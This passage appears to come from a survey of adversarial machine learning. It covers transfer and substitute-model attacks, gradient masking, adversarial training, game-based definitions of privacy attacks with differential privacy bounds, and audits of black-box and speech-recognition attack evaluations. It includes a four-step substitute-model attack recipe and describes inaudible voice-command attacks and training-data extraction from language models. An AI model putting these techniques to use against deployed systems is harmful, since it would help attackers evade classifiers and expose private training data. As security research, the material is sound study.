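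*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later survey, cites experiments in which transfer did not always occur and describes its causes as not well understood. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) mentions a rival explanation, that models learn fragile patterns from the dataset. Different models that had learned the same patterns would then be vulnerable to the same changes.

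Transfer is also less useful to an attacker who wants one particular wrong label. Papernot and colleagues listed this difficulty as a take-away in their preprint but removed the take-away from the published version, which cites a method for improving the odds by fooling several substitute models at once. The 2020 survey reports that examples aimed at a particular label rarely keep that label when they transfer. This difficulty doesn't protect a malware classifier, because it has only two labels and any error on a malicious file is the one the attacker wants.

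### Why hiding gradients fails

Most white-box attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, so defenders tried to make the gradient useless. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* named this approach "gradient masking". The defence flattens the model's output around each training point, so the gradient there is close to zero and an attack that follows it stalls, as happened by accident in the PDF experiments. The nearby inputs that the model gets wrong still exist, but they are harder to find from that starting point.

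The attacker can find them with a substitute model, in four steps:

1. Collect a small set of inputs, perhaps 100, and query the target for their labels.
2. Train a substitute on them, then create new inputs by moving the old ones slightly in directions to which the substitute is sensitive.
3. Query the target for the new labels, retrain the substitute and repeat a few times.
4. Compute adversarial examples on the substitute, whose gradients nobody has masked, and send them to the target.

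The attacker doesn't need confidence scores or knowledge of the target's architecture. The researchers tested the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through commercial online services. They fooled a MetaMind model with 84.24% of their examples. With 800 queries to each model and ε = 0.3, they fooled a model hosted by Amazon with 96.19% of their examples and one hosted by Google with 88.94%. The number of queries doubles with every repetition, so they also developed a way of sampling the new inputs to limit the total.

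The best-known defense to fail was defensive distillation, which Papernot and McDaniel had helped to invent. The defender trains one network, uses it to label data with class probabilities instead of single labels, and trains a second network, whose output is smoother, on those probabilities. According to *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), distillation at first cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Success returned to almost 100% when attackers used the scores the network computes just before it converts them into probabilities. The substitute attack also worked at every distillation setting tested.

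Papernot and colleagues drew their most important conclusion about defences from this. If a defence interferes with the search for adversarial examples but leaves the model's errors in place, an attacker can evade it with examples from a substitute model. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) likewise concludes that defensive distillation destroys gradients instead of reducing the model's error.

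The experiments in *Practical Black-Box Attacks* also show the limits of this conclusion. The researchers trained digit classifiers on adversarial examples of one size, then attacked them both directly and through a substitute:

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success of direct attack | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
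| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The direct attacker knows everything about the model, so it should do at least as well as an attacker who has only a substitute. In the first two rows it does much worse, which is a sign of masked gradients. In the last two rows the substitute helps little or not at all. Training on larger changes seems to have removed some of the errors themselves, at least for this attack on these digits. A substitute therefore does not defeat every defended model, and "any defence" in the take-away must mean any defence that only masks gradients.

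Hiding gradients also fails against some attacks that don't rely on transfer. The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* uses only the target's final decisions and never computes a gradient, so masking gradients doesn't protect against it. It also broke defensive distillation.

### Advice on adversarial training

Adversarial training, the defence in the table above, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The 2018 SoK reports an early success in which Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They recomputed the adversarial examples throughout training as the model changed.

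Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network with the fast gradient sign method, the same attack they had used to train it. Adversarial examples generated from the original, undefended network fooled the defended one slightly more often, with an error rate of 19.6%. When the defended network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The drop in error is evidence that training can help against a known attack, but it doesn't show how the network would fare against a different one.

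In the 2016 preprint, Papernot and colleagues wrote that "it is essential to include adversarial examples produced by all known attacks", because the defence does not adapt to new ones. In the 2018 version, they wrote instead that it is "impossible to fully cover the ML task's data domain", and they expected future defences to need models whose predictions become uncertain when an input is far from the training data.

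The earlier advice had an obvious problem, since a defender who trains on every known attack is still exposed to new ones. Both versions cite experiments in which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generated the training examples with one method and attacked the model with another. The published version states more bluntly that the model was no longer robust.

Tramèr and colleagues, again including Papernot and McDaniel, tested a large image classifier that Kurakin, Goodfellow and another researcher had trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack, which computes the gradient only once. The same kind of attack produced an error rate of 69.6% on the undefended model and 26.6% on the defended one. The defense was less effective against two other attacks. Examples made using a different, undefended model raised the defended model's error rate to 36.3%, and adding a small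 random step before computing the gradient raised it to 64.8%.

During training, the model had learned to mask its own gradient. In principle, a model can reduce its loss on single-step examples either by classifying them correctly or by making the attack produce weak examples. The defended model had mostly done the second, by developing sharp bends in its loss close to each image. The random step moved the attacker past these bends. Adding more single-step attacks to the training set might not have fixed this, because the model's own parameters determined how strong its training examples were. Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some examples from other, fixed models instead. This improved resistance to transferred attacks but not to multi-step white-box attacks.

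The published advice may be too pessimistic, however, if it discourages adversarial training altogether. Tramèr and colleagues also describe work by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, who trained models on examples that came close to maximising the loss within a fixed limit. Their MNIST models resisted white-box attackers who stayed within that limit. This training doesn't cover the whole domain, but a defender with a clear threat model may not need it to.

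The alternative, making models uncertain, also has difficulties. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), the text of a keynote talk, Papernot points out that attackers can manipulate a network's confidence as well as the labels it predicts. He suggests checking whether the training data contains similar examples that support the prediction, instead of relying on the confidence score.

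### The "no free lunch" result

The preprint ends with a mathematical argument about accuracy and robustness that the published paper omits. The argument assumes that ordinary inputs and their labels come from a probability distribution D. A developer chooses a model from some class H, such as all linear classifiers, and L is the expected loss of the best model in H. At test time, the attacker replaces D with a different distribution.

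Papernot and colleagues called an attack α-effective if even the best model in H for the attacker's distribution has an expected loss of L + α. This definition is demanding because the developer could not get below that loss even by retraining on the attacker's examples.

Now suppose that an attacker appears with probability q, and that the attack is at least α₀-effective. Any model from H then has an expected loss of at least L + α₀ when the attacker is present and at least L otherwise. On average the loss is at least

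q(L + α₀) + (1 − q)L = L + qα₀.

For example, if L is 2%, the attacker appears 10% of the time and α₀ is 30 percentage points, the developer can't get the expected loss below 5%, even by choosing at random among several models.

The second theorem applies when a larger class H′ contains H and, for every distribution, has a model whose expected loss is at least β lower. Papernot and colleagues argued that some model in H′ then has an expected loss of at most L + qα₀ − β. If β is one percentage point, the 5% in the example falls to 4%.

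A more complex model class needs more training data, and with too little it will overfit, fitting accidental patterns in the training set. Developers usually have a dataset of fixed size, so they have to compromise. Papernot and colleagues did not think that accuracy and robustness were opposed in principle, and pointed out that nobody can fool a classifier that is right on every possible input.

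The theorems depend on strong assumptions:

- The developer has enough data to find nearly the best model in the class, which sets aside the very shortage that causes the trade-off.
- An α-effective attack exists. Papernot and colleagues illustrated why this was plausible, but left open when it is true for an attacker with limited means. Once it is granted, the first theorem follows in a couple of lines.
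- The attacker targets the simpler class H. If the attacker finds an effective attack on H′, the benefit of the larger class disappears.
- The larger class does better on every distribution, which is impossible where the simpler class already makes no errors.

The proof of the second theorem also has a gap. It selects the model in H′ that does best on the attacker's inputs, then assumes that the same model beats the best simple model by β on ordinary inputs. The definition of H′ guarantees a good model for each distribution separately, but it doesn't guarantee one model that is good for both, which is what a developer who has to deploy a single model needs.

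Along with the theorems, the published version drops the preprint's introduction to learning theory and its analysis of attacker and defender as players in a game. Papernot and colleagues still observed, informally, that complexity makes a model hard to defend but that robust models seem to need it, which might put defenders at a fundamental disadvantage. They also still called for a theory of how sensitive models are to their data, but did not begin to develop one in this version.

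### What the threat model handles badly

Availability fits the threat model poorly, as Papernot and colleagues admitted when they called it "ill defined for a model in isolation". A model is a function that returns an output for every input, so it makes sense to call it unavailable only when a server, car or network depends on it. If an attacker shows a driverless car images that make it stop, the model has made an integrity error, and the owner has lost the use of the car. The grid has no column for availability, and the text describes lower confidence as both an integrity problem and an availability problem.

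A secure model does not make a secure system. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that even if a driverless car's vision works perfectly, other vehicles may still be unable to use the road. They left such questions outside the paper's scope, although the pipeline was meant to cover the whole system.

The ladders rank attackers by knowledge and access, but not by how much effort an attack takes, an issue Papernot raised in the 2018 keynote. Early work on evasion had considered the attacker's effort, but most recent work had not, probably because researchers had turned to image classifiers, whose inputs are quick and easy to change. An intruder on a network may have to do far more work for each attempt. The same focus on images had led researchers to define attackers by the mathematical distance between two inputs, which Papernot thought made sense only for images.

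The separate ladders for training time and test time have a similar drawback, because they don't easily accommodate an attacker who poisons a model and later evades it, or a defence against one attack that makes another easier. In the keynote, Papernot asked how defending against adversarial examples affects a model's robustness to poisoning, and said that researchers had hardly explored such interactions.

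## Defining privacy attacks as formal games

Papernot and colleagues sorted privacy attacks by what the attacker knows and wants, but they did not define exactly what counts as success. Other researchers wrote their own definitions and often gave different attacks the same name. In 2016, for example, Xi Wu and colleagues formally defined "model inversion" as working out a missing detail of a training record, an attack now usually called attribute inference. A later group used "model inversion" for attacks on anyone in the population, whether or not their record was in the training data. Two papers could therefore report success rates for "model inversion" that measured different things.

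In *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2023) collected the formal definitions of attacks on training data, rewrote them in one notation, and worked out which attacks imply which others. They drew the definitions from the peer-reviewed papers up to August 2022 that cited either of two early works on the subject.

### A game borrowed from cryptography

Cryptographers often define security with a game. An attacker picks two messages and gives them to a second player, the challenger, who encrypts one at random and returns the result. The attacker then guesses which message was encrypted. If no attacker can do noticeably better than chance, the cipher hides the message's contents. The rules fix what the attacker sees and what counts as winning, but not how the attacker works. *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge* lists an earlier SoK on game-based definitions,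 published at Oakland in 2015, which was about secret ballots.

In a privacy game, the challenger plays the owner of a machine learning system. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records. Let D be the distribution that patients' records come from, n the number of records in the training set and T the training algorithm. Salem and colleagues start from a membership inference game by Samuel Yeom and colleagues:

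1. The challenger draws a training set S of n records independently from D.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin to get a secret bit b, which is 0 or 1.
3. If b = 0, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. If b = 1, the challenger draws a new record z from D.
4. The challenger trains a model θ by running T on S.
5. The attacker receives θ, z, T, D and n, guesses b, and wins if the guess is right.

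This attacker has white-box access. In a black-box version, the challenger may return only labels, without confidence scores, and may limit the number of queries.

### Advantage

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time, so a success rate has to be compared with a baseline. Salem and colleagues use advantage, a standard measure in cryptography. If P is the probability that the attacker wins and G is the probability of winning without access to the model, then

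Adv = (P − G)/(1 − G).

An attack with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing, and one with an advantage of 1 always succeeds. In the membership game, G is ½, so Adv = 2P − 1.

Suppose the two players play 1,000 games, and z comes from the training set in 500 of them. The attacker answers "member" in 350 of those 500 games and, wrongly, in 150 of the other 500. It is right in 350 games of each kind, or 700 in total, so P is 0.7 and the advantage is 0.4. The true positive rate (350/500 = 0.7) minus the false positive rate (150/500 = 0.3) is also 0.4.

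The baseline matters more when the secret's possible values aren't equally likely. If 90% of patients don't have a certain disease, an attacker who always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time and has an advantage of 0. An attacker who is right 95% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. It can be hard to tell how well an attacker would do without the model. *DeSIA* (2025), which studies attacks on published statistics, avoids this problem with a game in which the defender first replaces everyone's sensitive value with a random one.

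Small changes to the rules can make an advantage meaningless. In step 3, a new record from D may also be in S. Some researchers rule this out by drawing non-members only from outside S. Suppose half of all records are identical blank forms, and the rest are spread evenly over many other possibilities. A large training set almost certainly contains a blank form, so under this rule a non-member is almost never blank, while a member is blank half the time. An attacker who answers "member" only for blank forms gets an advantage of almost 0.5 without looking at the model.

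Salem and colleagues give a version of this example as a warning, but later list the same choice among the less important ones. Both remarks can be right, because the two rules give nearly the same game when records rarely repeat, as with photographs. Researchers still use both rules. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) draws non-members from outside the training set, while *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) draws them from the whole population.

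### The other four games

| Game | What the attacker has besides the model | What the attacker must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | Whether it was in the training set |
| Attribute inference | Part of a record | The missing part |
| Property inference | Two possible data distributions | Which one the training data came from |
| Reconstruction | All the training records but one | The remaining record |
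| Differential privacy | All the training records but one, and two candidates for the last place, all chosen by the attacker | Which candidate the challenger used |

Attribute inference follows the same steps as membership inference, except that the challenger withholds part of z. If a model reveals that smokers often have lung disease, an attacker can guess a smoker's diagnosis whether or not that smoker's record was in the training set. The coin flip makes it possible to correct for such general knowledge, because the advantage is the success rate on training records minus the success rate on new ones. In the model inversion game, z always comes from the population, and Salem and colleagues leave open whether success in that game violates privacy.

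In property inference, the secret concerns the dataset as a whole. For example, the challenger might have one distribution with 50% women and another with 20%, and flip a coin to choose which one to draw the training data from.

In the reconstruction game, the challenger draws the missing record from a prior instead of flipping a coin. The prior is a distribution that represents what the attacker already suspects, and the attacker wins by producing a record close enough to the missing one. Attackers on language models usually know far less, so Salem and colleagues wrote separate games for them. In one, the challenger inserts a sentence such as "the PIN is" followed by four random digits into the training data several times, and the attacker tries to recover the digits by querying the model.

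The differential privacy game gives the attacker the most control. It restates the definition of differential privacy with an explicit attacker.

### Turning one attack into another

A reduction is a recipe for turning an attacker on one game into an attacker on another. Salem and colleagues call game G₁ reducible to game G₂ if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every attacker A on G₂, there is an attacker B on G₁ with

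Adv(B) ≥ c · Adv(A).

This also guarantees that if no attacker can get an advantage above p in G₁, none can get an advantage above p/c in G₂.

For example, suppose attacker A has an advantage of 0.4 in the membership game. Attacker B can use A to play the differential privacy game:

1. B draws n − 1 records and two candidates, z₀ and z₁, at random from D, and gives them all to the challenger.
2. The challenger flips a coin, adds z₀ or z₁ to the n − 1 records, and trains a model.
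3. B shows A the model and z₀, and repeats A's answer.

A sees a training record if the challenger used z₀, and otherwise a new record not used in training. This is exactly the membership game, so B's advantage is also 0.4 and c is 1. Therefore, an algorithm that limits every attacker's advantage to at most 0.1 in the differential privacy game also limits every membership attacker's advantage to at most 0.1.

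No such guarantee holds in the opposite direction. Suppose each record is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the "model" is the total. Salem and colleagues prove that a membership attacker's advantage is at most 1/√n for n records, or 0.01 for 10,000, because the randomness of the other records hides any single one. But the attacker in the differential privacy game knows the other records and can subtract them from the total to get the last one, which gives that attacker an advantage of 1.

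The same subtraction wins the reconstruction game because the attacker starts out knowing almost everything, even though recovering a whole record sounds harder than recognising one. Salem and colleagues also considered a membership attacker with the same knowledge. Resistance to that attacker does imply resistance to reconstruction, at least when there are two candidates for the missing record.

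A training algorithm that resists attacks in the differential privacy game also resists them in every other game except property inference, which has no reduction to or from any of the others. Differential privacy hides one person's contribution, but property inference targets a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of women among 10,000 patients, which hardly depends on any one person.

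Some of the reductions are too weak to be very useful. One turns a membership attacker into a reconstruction attacker, who picks a possible record at random and uses the membership attack to test whether it was in the training set. The constant c is 1 divided by the number of possible records, so with a million possible records, a membership advantage of 0.4 becomes a reconstruction advantage of 0.0000004.

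Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, get a much stronger result with a game in which the attacker designs the data distribution and tests every candidate record instead of one. For 1,000 training records and a failure rate of about 1%, their construction uses 1,000²/0.01 = 100 million candidates. A membership test that recognises 30% of the training records would recover about 300 of them. To usually avoid false records across 100 million tests, it needs a false positive rate of around one in ten billion. Levi and Dagan prove that an attack of this kind works against any sufficiently accurate algorithm for a certain class of learning problems, on data designed to be hard for that algorithm. They point out that this doesn't imply that any particular model trained on particular data is vulnerable.

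### The limit from differential privacy

The reductions are most useful when somebody has already proved a limit for one of the games. Salem and colleagues take theirs from Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. A training algorithm T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any training sets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set R of possible models,

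Pr[T(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S′) ∈ R] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, typically less than 1/n.

Now let R be the set of models for which the attacker answers "z₀". Let t be the probability of that answer when the challenger used z₀ (the true positive rate), and f the probability when the challenger used z₁ (the false positive rate). The definition gives

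t ≤ e^ε · f + δ.

Applying it to the models outside R, with the two training sets swapped, gives

1 − f ≤ e^ε · (1 − t) + δ.

Adding these and solving for t − f, which is the advantage, gives

Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The same limit applies to membership inference because of the reduction above. When δ is negligible and ε is 1, the advantage is at most 0.46, so the attacker is right at most 73% of the time. Yeom and colleagues' earlier limit, e^ε − 1, would be 1.72 here, which is uninformative because the advantage can't exceed 1. When ε is 10, the new limit is 0.9999, so it guarantees almost no protection.

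Yet developers of deep learning models often accept an ε just under 10, and known reconstruction attacks tend to fail even above that. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the usual calculation is too pessimistic. It uses a single pair of ε and δ, but a real algorithm satisfies the definition for many pairs, which together allow a tighter limit.

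Kulynych and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US Census, whose state-level data has an ε of 10.6. By the standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of guessing someone's attribute by more than 99 percentage points. Their own analysis limits the increase to 52 points in the worst case, and to less than 0.001 points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Their limits also let developers add about 20% less noise for the same level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text classification task.

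Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, cover attacks on several people at once, provided their secrets are independent. If an attacker could guess one person's secret with probability p before seeing the model, and δ is 0, the probability afterwards is at most

e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

When ε is 1, the limit is the same 73% for a coin flip but only 0.027% for a random four-digit PIN. When ε is 10, the limit for the PIN rises to 69%, so a large ε can be unsafe even if the secret is hard to guess.

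### The case study

Humphries and colleagues doubted that members and non-members always come from the same population. They imagined a city with several hospitals, one of which trains a model on its patients. The attacker has to tell a patient of that hospital from a patient of another. The attacker knows the statistics of each hospital's patients, but not which hospital trained the model.

The limit from differential privacy doesn't hold in this game. In an extreme case, all of a hospital's records are identical, so switching hospitals changes all n records and the guarantee weakens from ε to nε. In one experiment, Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split 1994 US census records into two dissimilar groups, trained models on 10,000 records from one group and took the non-members from the other. Existing attacks did much better than when members and non-members were mixed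 at random. Humphries and colleagues reported that dependencies in the data can allow perfect membership inference even against differentially private models. They stressed that this doesn't break differential privacy, which doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that exploit such dependencies.

Salem and colleagues prove that the hospital game combines two attacks. They add an intermediate game in which the challenger replaces the training record with a new patient from the same hospital. An attacker who does better in the original game can tell training records from other records at the same hospital, which is membership inference. Any success that remains in the intermediate game comes from recognising the hospital, which is property inference. It follows that

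Adv(hospital game) ≤ max Adv(membership) + max Adv(property),

with the first maximum over hospitals and the second over pairs of hospitals.

Suppose the hospital uses differential privacy with an ε of 0.1, which limits the first term to 0.05. If an attacker can recognise the hospital with an advantage of 0.9, the limit for the whole game is 0.95, nearly all of it from property inference. The result explains why attacks in this game can succeed against differentially private models. It also casts some doubt on calling them membership inference. A real hospital has patients whose records it didn't use for training, and an attacker who can only recognise the hospital can't tell them from those whose records it did use. (Some tests of membership inference on language models later ran into much the same problem.)

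### Average and worst-case records

In the basic membership game, the challenger picks the record at random, so the advantage is an average over records. Suppose an attack correctly identifies the 1% of members with the most unusual records and answers "non-member" for everyone else. Its advantage is 0.01. An attack that answers "member" for 51% of members and 50% of non-members has the same advantage, but it doesn't identify anyone with confidence.

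Salem and colleagues were aware of this problem. They describe one variant that fixes the record in advance, to measure the risk to one person, and another that lets the attacker choose it, to measure the worst case. They also discuss an alternative measure from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, which would separate the two attacks above. They kept advantage because it is easy to interpret and directly related to differential privacy.

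Other researchers have moved towards measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. *ImpMIA* (2025) points out that an attack can do well on average measures and still find no members when the false positive rate must be 0.1% or less. The SoK's theorems are about advantage, so they don't automatically apply to this measure. The true and false positive rates do carry over in the reduction from the differential privacy game, because A sees exactly what it would see in the membership game, but a reader would have to check the other reductions one by one.

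A person's risk also depends on who else is in the data. A 90-year-old might stand out in one hospital's records but not in another's. Researchers usually average this risk over many randomly drawn training sets, and *Lost in the Averages* (2024) reports that doing so misclassifies a substantial number of records as low risk. It proposes measuring the risk for the specific dataset used to train the model. Salem and colleagues' framework allows this because a game can take a fixed training set as input, but their basic membership game draws a new one each time.

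### What the attacker knows

Attackers in these games may know more than real ones would. The basic membership attacker knows the exact distribution of the data, and the attacker in the differential privacy game knows all but one of the training records. Humphries and colleagues called the second assumption unrealistic. They added that real model owners train once, without flipping a coin to decide what to train on, and the attacker then asks about a record. Most games also put no limit on the attacker's computing power.

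Assumptions that favor the attacker are fine for proving that a model is safe, because a guarantee against a strong attacker also covers weaker ones. They are less suitable for showing that a model is unsafe, since an attack that requires all but one of the training records may never happen.

Salem and colleagues argue that no single game suits every purpose and that researchers should assemble one that matches their own application. This is sensible, but it brings back part of the original problem. If every paper has its own game, readers can compare results only where somebody has proved a reduction between the games, although the differences are at least written down.

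They also hoped that games would help privacy managers and auditors, who have to combine formal guarantees, test results and loosely worded official guidance. They concede that games run one step at a time and so don't suit federated learning, in which many participants train a model together. Duddu and colleagues point out that the games also leave out collusion between attackers.

### Newer games

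Several recent games concern secrets other than membership in a training set. In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026), which builds on the SoK's games, a language model has access to company data, and an attacker tries to learn something without permission, such as a colleague's salary. The paper proves that the attacker's advantage is no greater than in attribute inference, so limits on attribute inference apply here too. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), the secret is a yes-or-no fact about the context, the text available to a model when it answers. The attacker sends a fixed number of queries and tries to infer the fact from harmless-looking answers.

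Other papers adapt membership inference to unlearning, where a developer tries to remove the influence of some records from a trained model. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu and Hu, 2024) uses a game to derive a measure of how well the removal worked. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the secret has three possible values: the record stayed in the training data, was removed, or was never there. The baseline is therefore one third instead of one half.

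*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) raises the more basic objection that limiting an attacker's advantage in the SoK's games doesn't limit extraction, in which an attacker gets a language model to output its training data. Those games measure improvement over a baseline. If an attacker could guess a text 60% of the time without the model and gets it 62% of the time with the model, the advantage is only 0.05, but the attacker still gets the text more often than not. The paper proposes a separate game for extraction.

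The names of games also still cause confusion. In the "membership inference security game" of *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the attacker has a whole dataset and must decide whether the model was trained on it or on a completely different one. This is usually much easier than deciding about a single record, so a high success rate in this game would be weak evidence of a risk to any one person.

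## Checking how adversarial example attacks were tested

Two papers can use the same formal definition of what an attack must achieve and still test their attacks under very different conditions, so some SoK authors have audited the experiments. They list the published attacks in a table, along with what each one assumes about the attacker. The table shows which settings nobody has tested and which papers compared attackers who had different advantages. The auditors then re-run some of the attacks under equal conditions.

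Security researchers checked testing methods in other areas before turning to adversarial examples. *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge* lists a 2012 paper on malware experiments and a 2019 paper on flawed benchmarks in systems security. Two later SoKs examined adversarial examples, one for image classifiers and one for speech systems, and others have since audited membership inference.

### Sorting 164 black-box attacks

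Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, searched 13 security, machine learning and computer vision conferences for black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023. They also followed up references and citations, and ended up with 164 attacks. Earlier surveys had grouped such attacks by method and compared success rates from incompatible settings. Suya and colleagues grouped them by four assumptions:

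- **Query access:** whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final image. A malware author who can't get hold of the victim's classifier has no such access.
- **Feedback:** whether the target returns only a label, confidence scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for all labels.
- **Data quality:** whether the attacker's own data overlaps completely, partly or not at all with the kind of data used to train the target.
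- **Data quantity:** whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

Feedback only matters to an attacker who can send queries, so the table has 24 cells. Half of them are empty.

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, little or no data | Several attacks | Several | One | Several |
| No overlap, plenty of data | None | None | None | None |
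| Partial overlap, little data | Several | None | None | One |
| Partial overlap, plenty of data | None | None | None | None |
| Complete overlap, little data | Several | Several | None | Several |
| Complete overlap, plenty of data | Several | Two | None | Several |

Some of the empty cells describe ordinary attackers. Commercial services often return scores for only the most likely labels, because a full list could contain tens of thousands. An attacker who wants to fool a medical image classifier may have no medical images but can easily download ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs.

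Suya and colleagues suspected that some of these settings were technically hard as well as neglected. They adapted the Square Attack, a random search that normally uses all the scores, to a target that returns only the top label and its score. The attacker wanted one particular wrong label and had up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack easily beat the only published attack designed for this setting, but SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label, did better still for most of the test. An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it, so a new attack that uses scores should at least beat the best attack that doesn't. Researchers therefore need to compare new attacks with existing ones from more restrictive settings too.

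### Giving the older attack the same resources

Baselines can also be too weak because they lack something the new attack has. In 2020 Yusuke Tashiro and colleagues proposed ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate (substitute) models to choose its queries. They reported that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, so it was unclear how much of the improvement came from the method rather than the surrogates.

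Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison with Tashiro's experimental set-up and its four surrogates. They added a version of the Square Attack that first tries adversarial examples made on the surrogates and starts searching only if these fail to transfer.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

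The new version, Hybrid-Square, needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Most of the reduction probably came from images that needed no search. For example, if 95% of the images transferred at the first query and the other 5% took 2,317 queries each, the average would be about 117.

This is good evidence that Tashiro's group used too weak a baseline, especially since Suya and two of the other authors had published the underlying idea before ODS-RGF appeared. It is weaker evidence about which search method is better, because ODS-RGF could also start by trying transferred examples, and Suya and colleagues didn't report how well that combination performs.

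### Rankings that changed with the measure

An attacker who can't query the target model prepares the image on surrogate models, changing it slightly at each step. Researchers usually compare such attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10 if any wrong label will do and 40 if the attacker wants a particular one. But some attacks take much longer per step than others, and a real attacker has no reason to stop after 40 steps.

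Suya and colleagues compared 11 of these transfer attacks on 100 ImageNet images that every target model classified correctly. They first gave each attack 100 steps, then 30 minutes per batch of five images. SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM after 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM was ahead with equal time because it ran nearly twice as fast. When MIDI-FGSM ran long enough, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than Admix-FGSM took to run 40 steps.

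Running an attack for longer does not always help. The examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, while success against the target often kept rising. Against one target with adversarial training, however, success peaked after about ten steps. An attacker who can't query the target can't see when success against it peaks, and neither success nor loss on the surrogates reliably showed when to stop. The peak success rates are therefore somewhat optimistic.

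The difficulty of the test also affected the ranking. Almost every attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against ordinary models when any wrong label counted as a success and the permitted change was large. Against a model with adversarial training, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by up to 30 percentage points. SMIMI-FGSM ranked first in most tests but ranked below two other attacks against one of the hardened models.

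For attackers who can send queries, Suya and colleagues compared BayesOpt, which chooses each query carefully, with RayS, a faster method. The BayesOpt paper did not include RayS, although it had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. When the target returned only labels, BayesOpt did better with few queries, as its authors had claimed, but RayS did much better for a given amount of computing time. When the target returned all the scores, the Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both measures. The Square Attack's first query, which only adds random noise, fooled the target about 35% of the time, so these tests were fairly easy.

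Computing time is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time on a single machine to keep the timings consistent. They used batches of five so that every attack would fit in memory, which may have penalised attacks that run more efficiently on larger batches. They also kept the settings from the original papers, which were presumably chosen for much shorter runs.

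### Why speech differs from images

In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2021), Abdullah, Warren and colleagues audited attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, which transcribe speech, and on systems that identify speakers. They posted the paper in July 2020 and presented it at Oakland the following year. They argued that results from images don't simply carry over to speech, because a speech system has more parts and its model works differently.

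An image classifier usually works directly on pixels, but a speech recogniser first filters the recording, cuts it into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, and extracts features with a fixed algorithm that roughly imitates the human ear. The model then estimates which character each frame contains. For the word "lock", this might give a string like "llo-ockk", which a decoder turns into a word.

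Each stage has something that attackers can exploit or must overcome. The feature extractor discards parts of the sound that people hear and keeps others that they barely notice. Signal processing attacks exploit this difference, for example by producing a command that people hear as noise. These attacks need little knowledge of the model, since they target the stage before it. Microphones can also pick up ultrasound, so some attacks use commands that people can't hear.

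Gradient-based attacks are harder on speech models than on image models. Many speech models carry information from one moment to the next, so the attacker has to optimise the whole recording at once, and the gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Some decoders have no usable gradient. If the attacker plays the sound through a loudspeaker, echoes, background noise and the microphone may destroy the adversarial changes.

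### Coding the speech attacks

Abdullah and colleagues' taxonomy starts with the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong output or a particular one. It then separates signal processing attacks from optimisation attacks, which search for a suitable change using either the model's gradient or repeated queries. A miscellaneous class covers the rest, such as attacks on the microphone.

An attacker may know up to five things about a system: the task, the filtering, the feature extraction, the model and the decoding. A white-box attacker knows all five and a grey-box attacker knows some of them. A black-box attacker knows only the task, for instance that the system transcribes English. Abdullah and colleagues added a "no-box" attacker who doesn't know even the task, such as a caller who suspects that somebody is automatically transcribing the call.

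They also recorded practical details:

- how much of the recording the attacker has to change
- whether the result is inaudible, noisy or clean to a human listener
- how many queries the attack takes, and whether the system returns probabilities
- whether the sound still works when it travels through the air or over a telephone line, and at what distance

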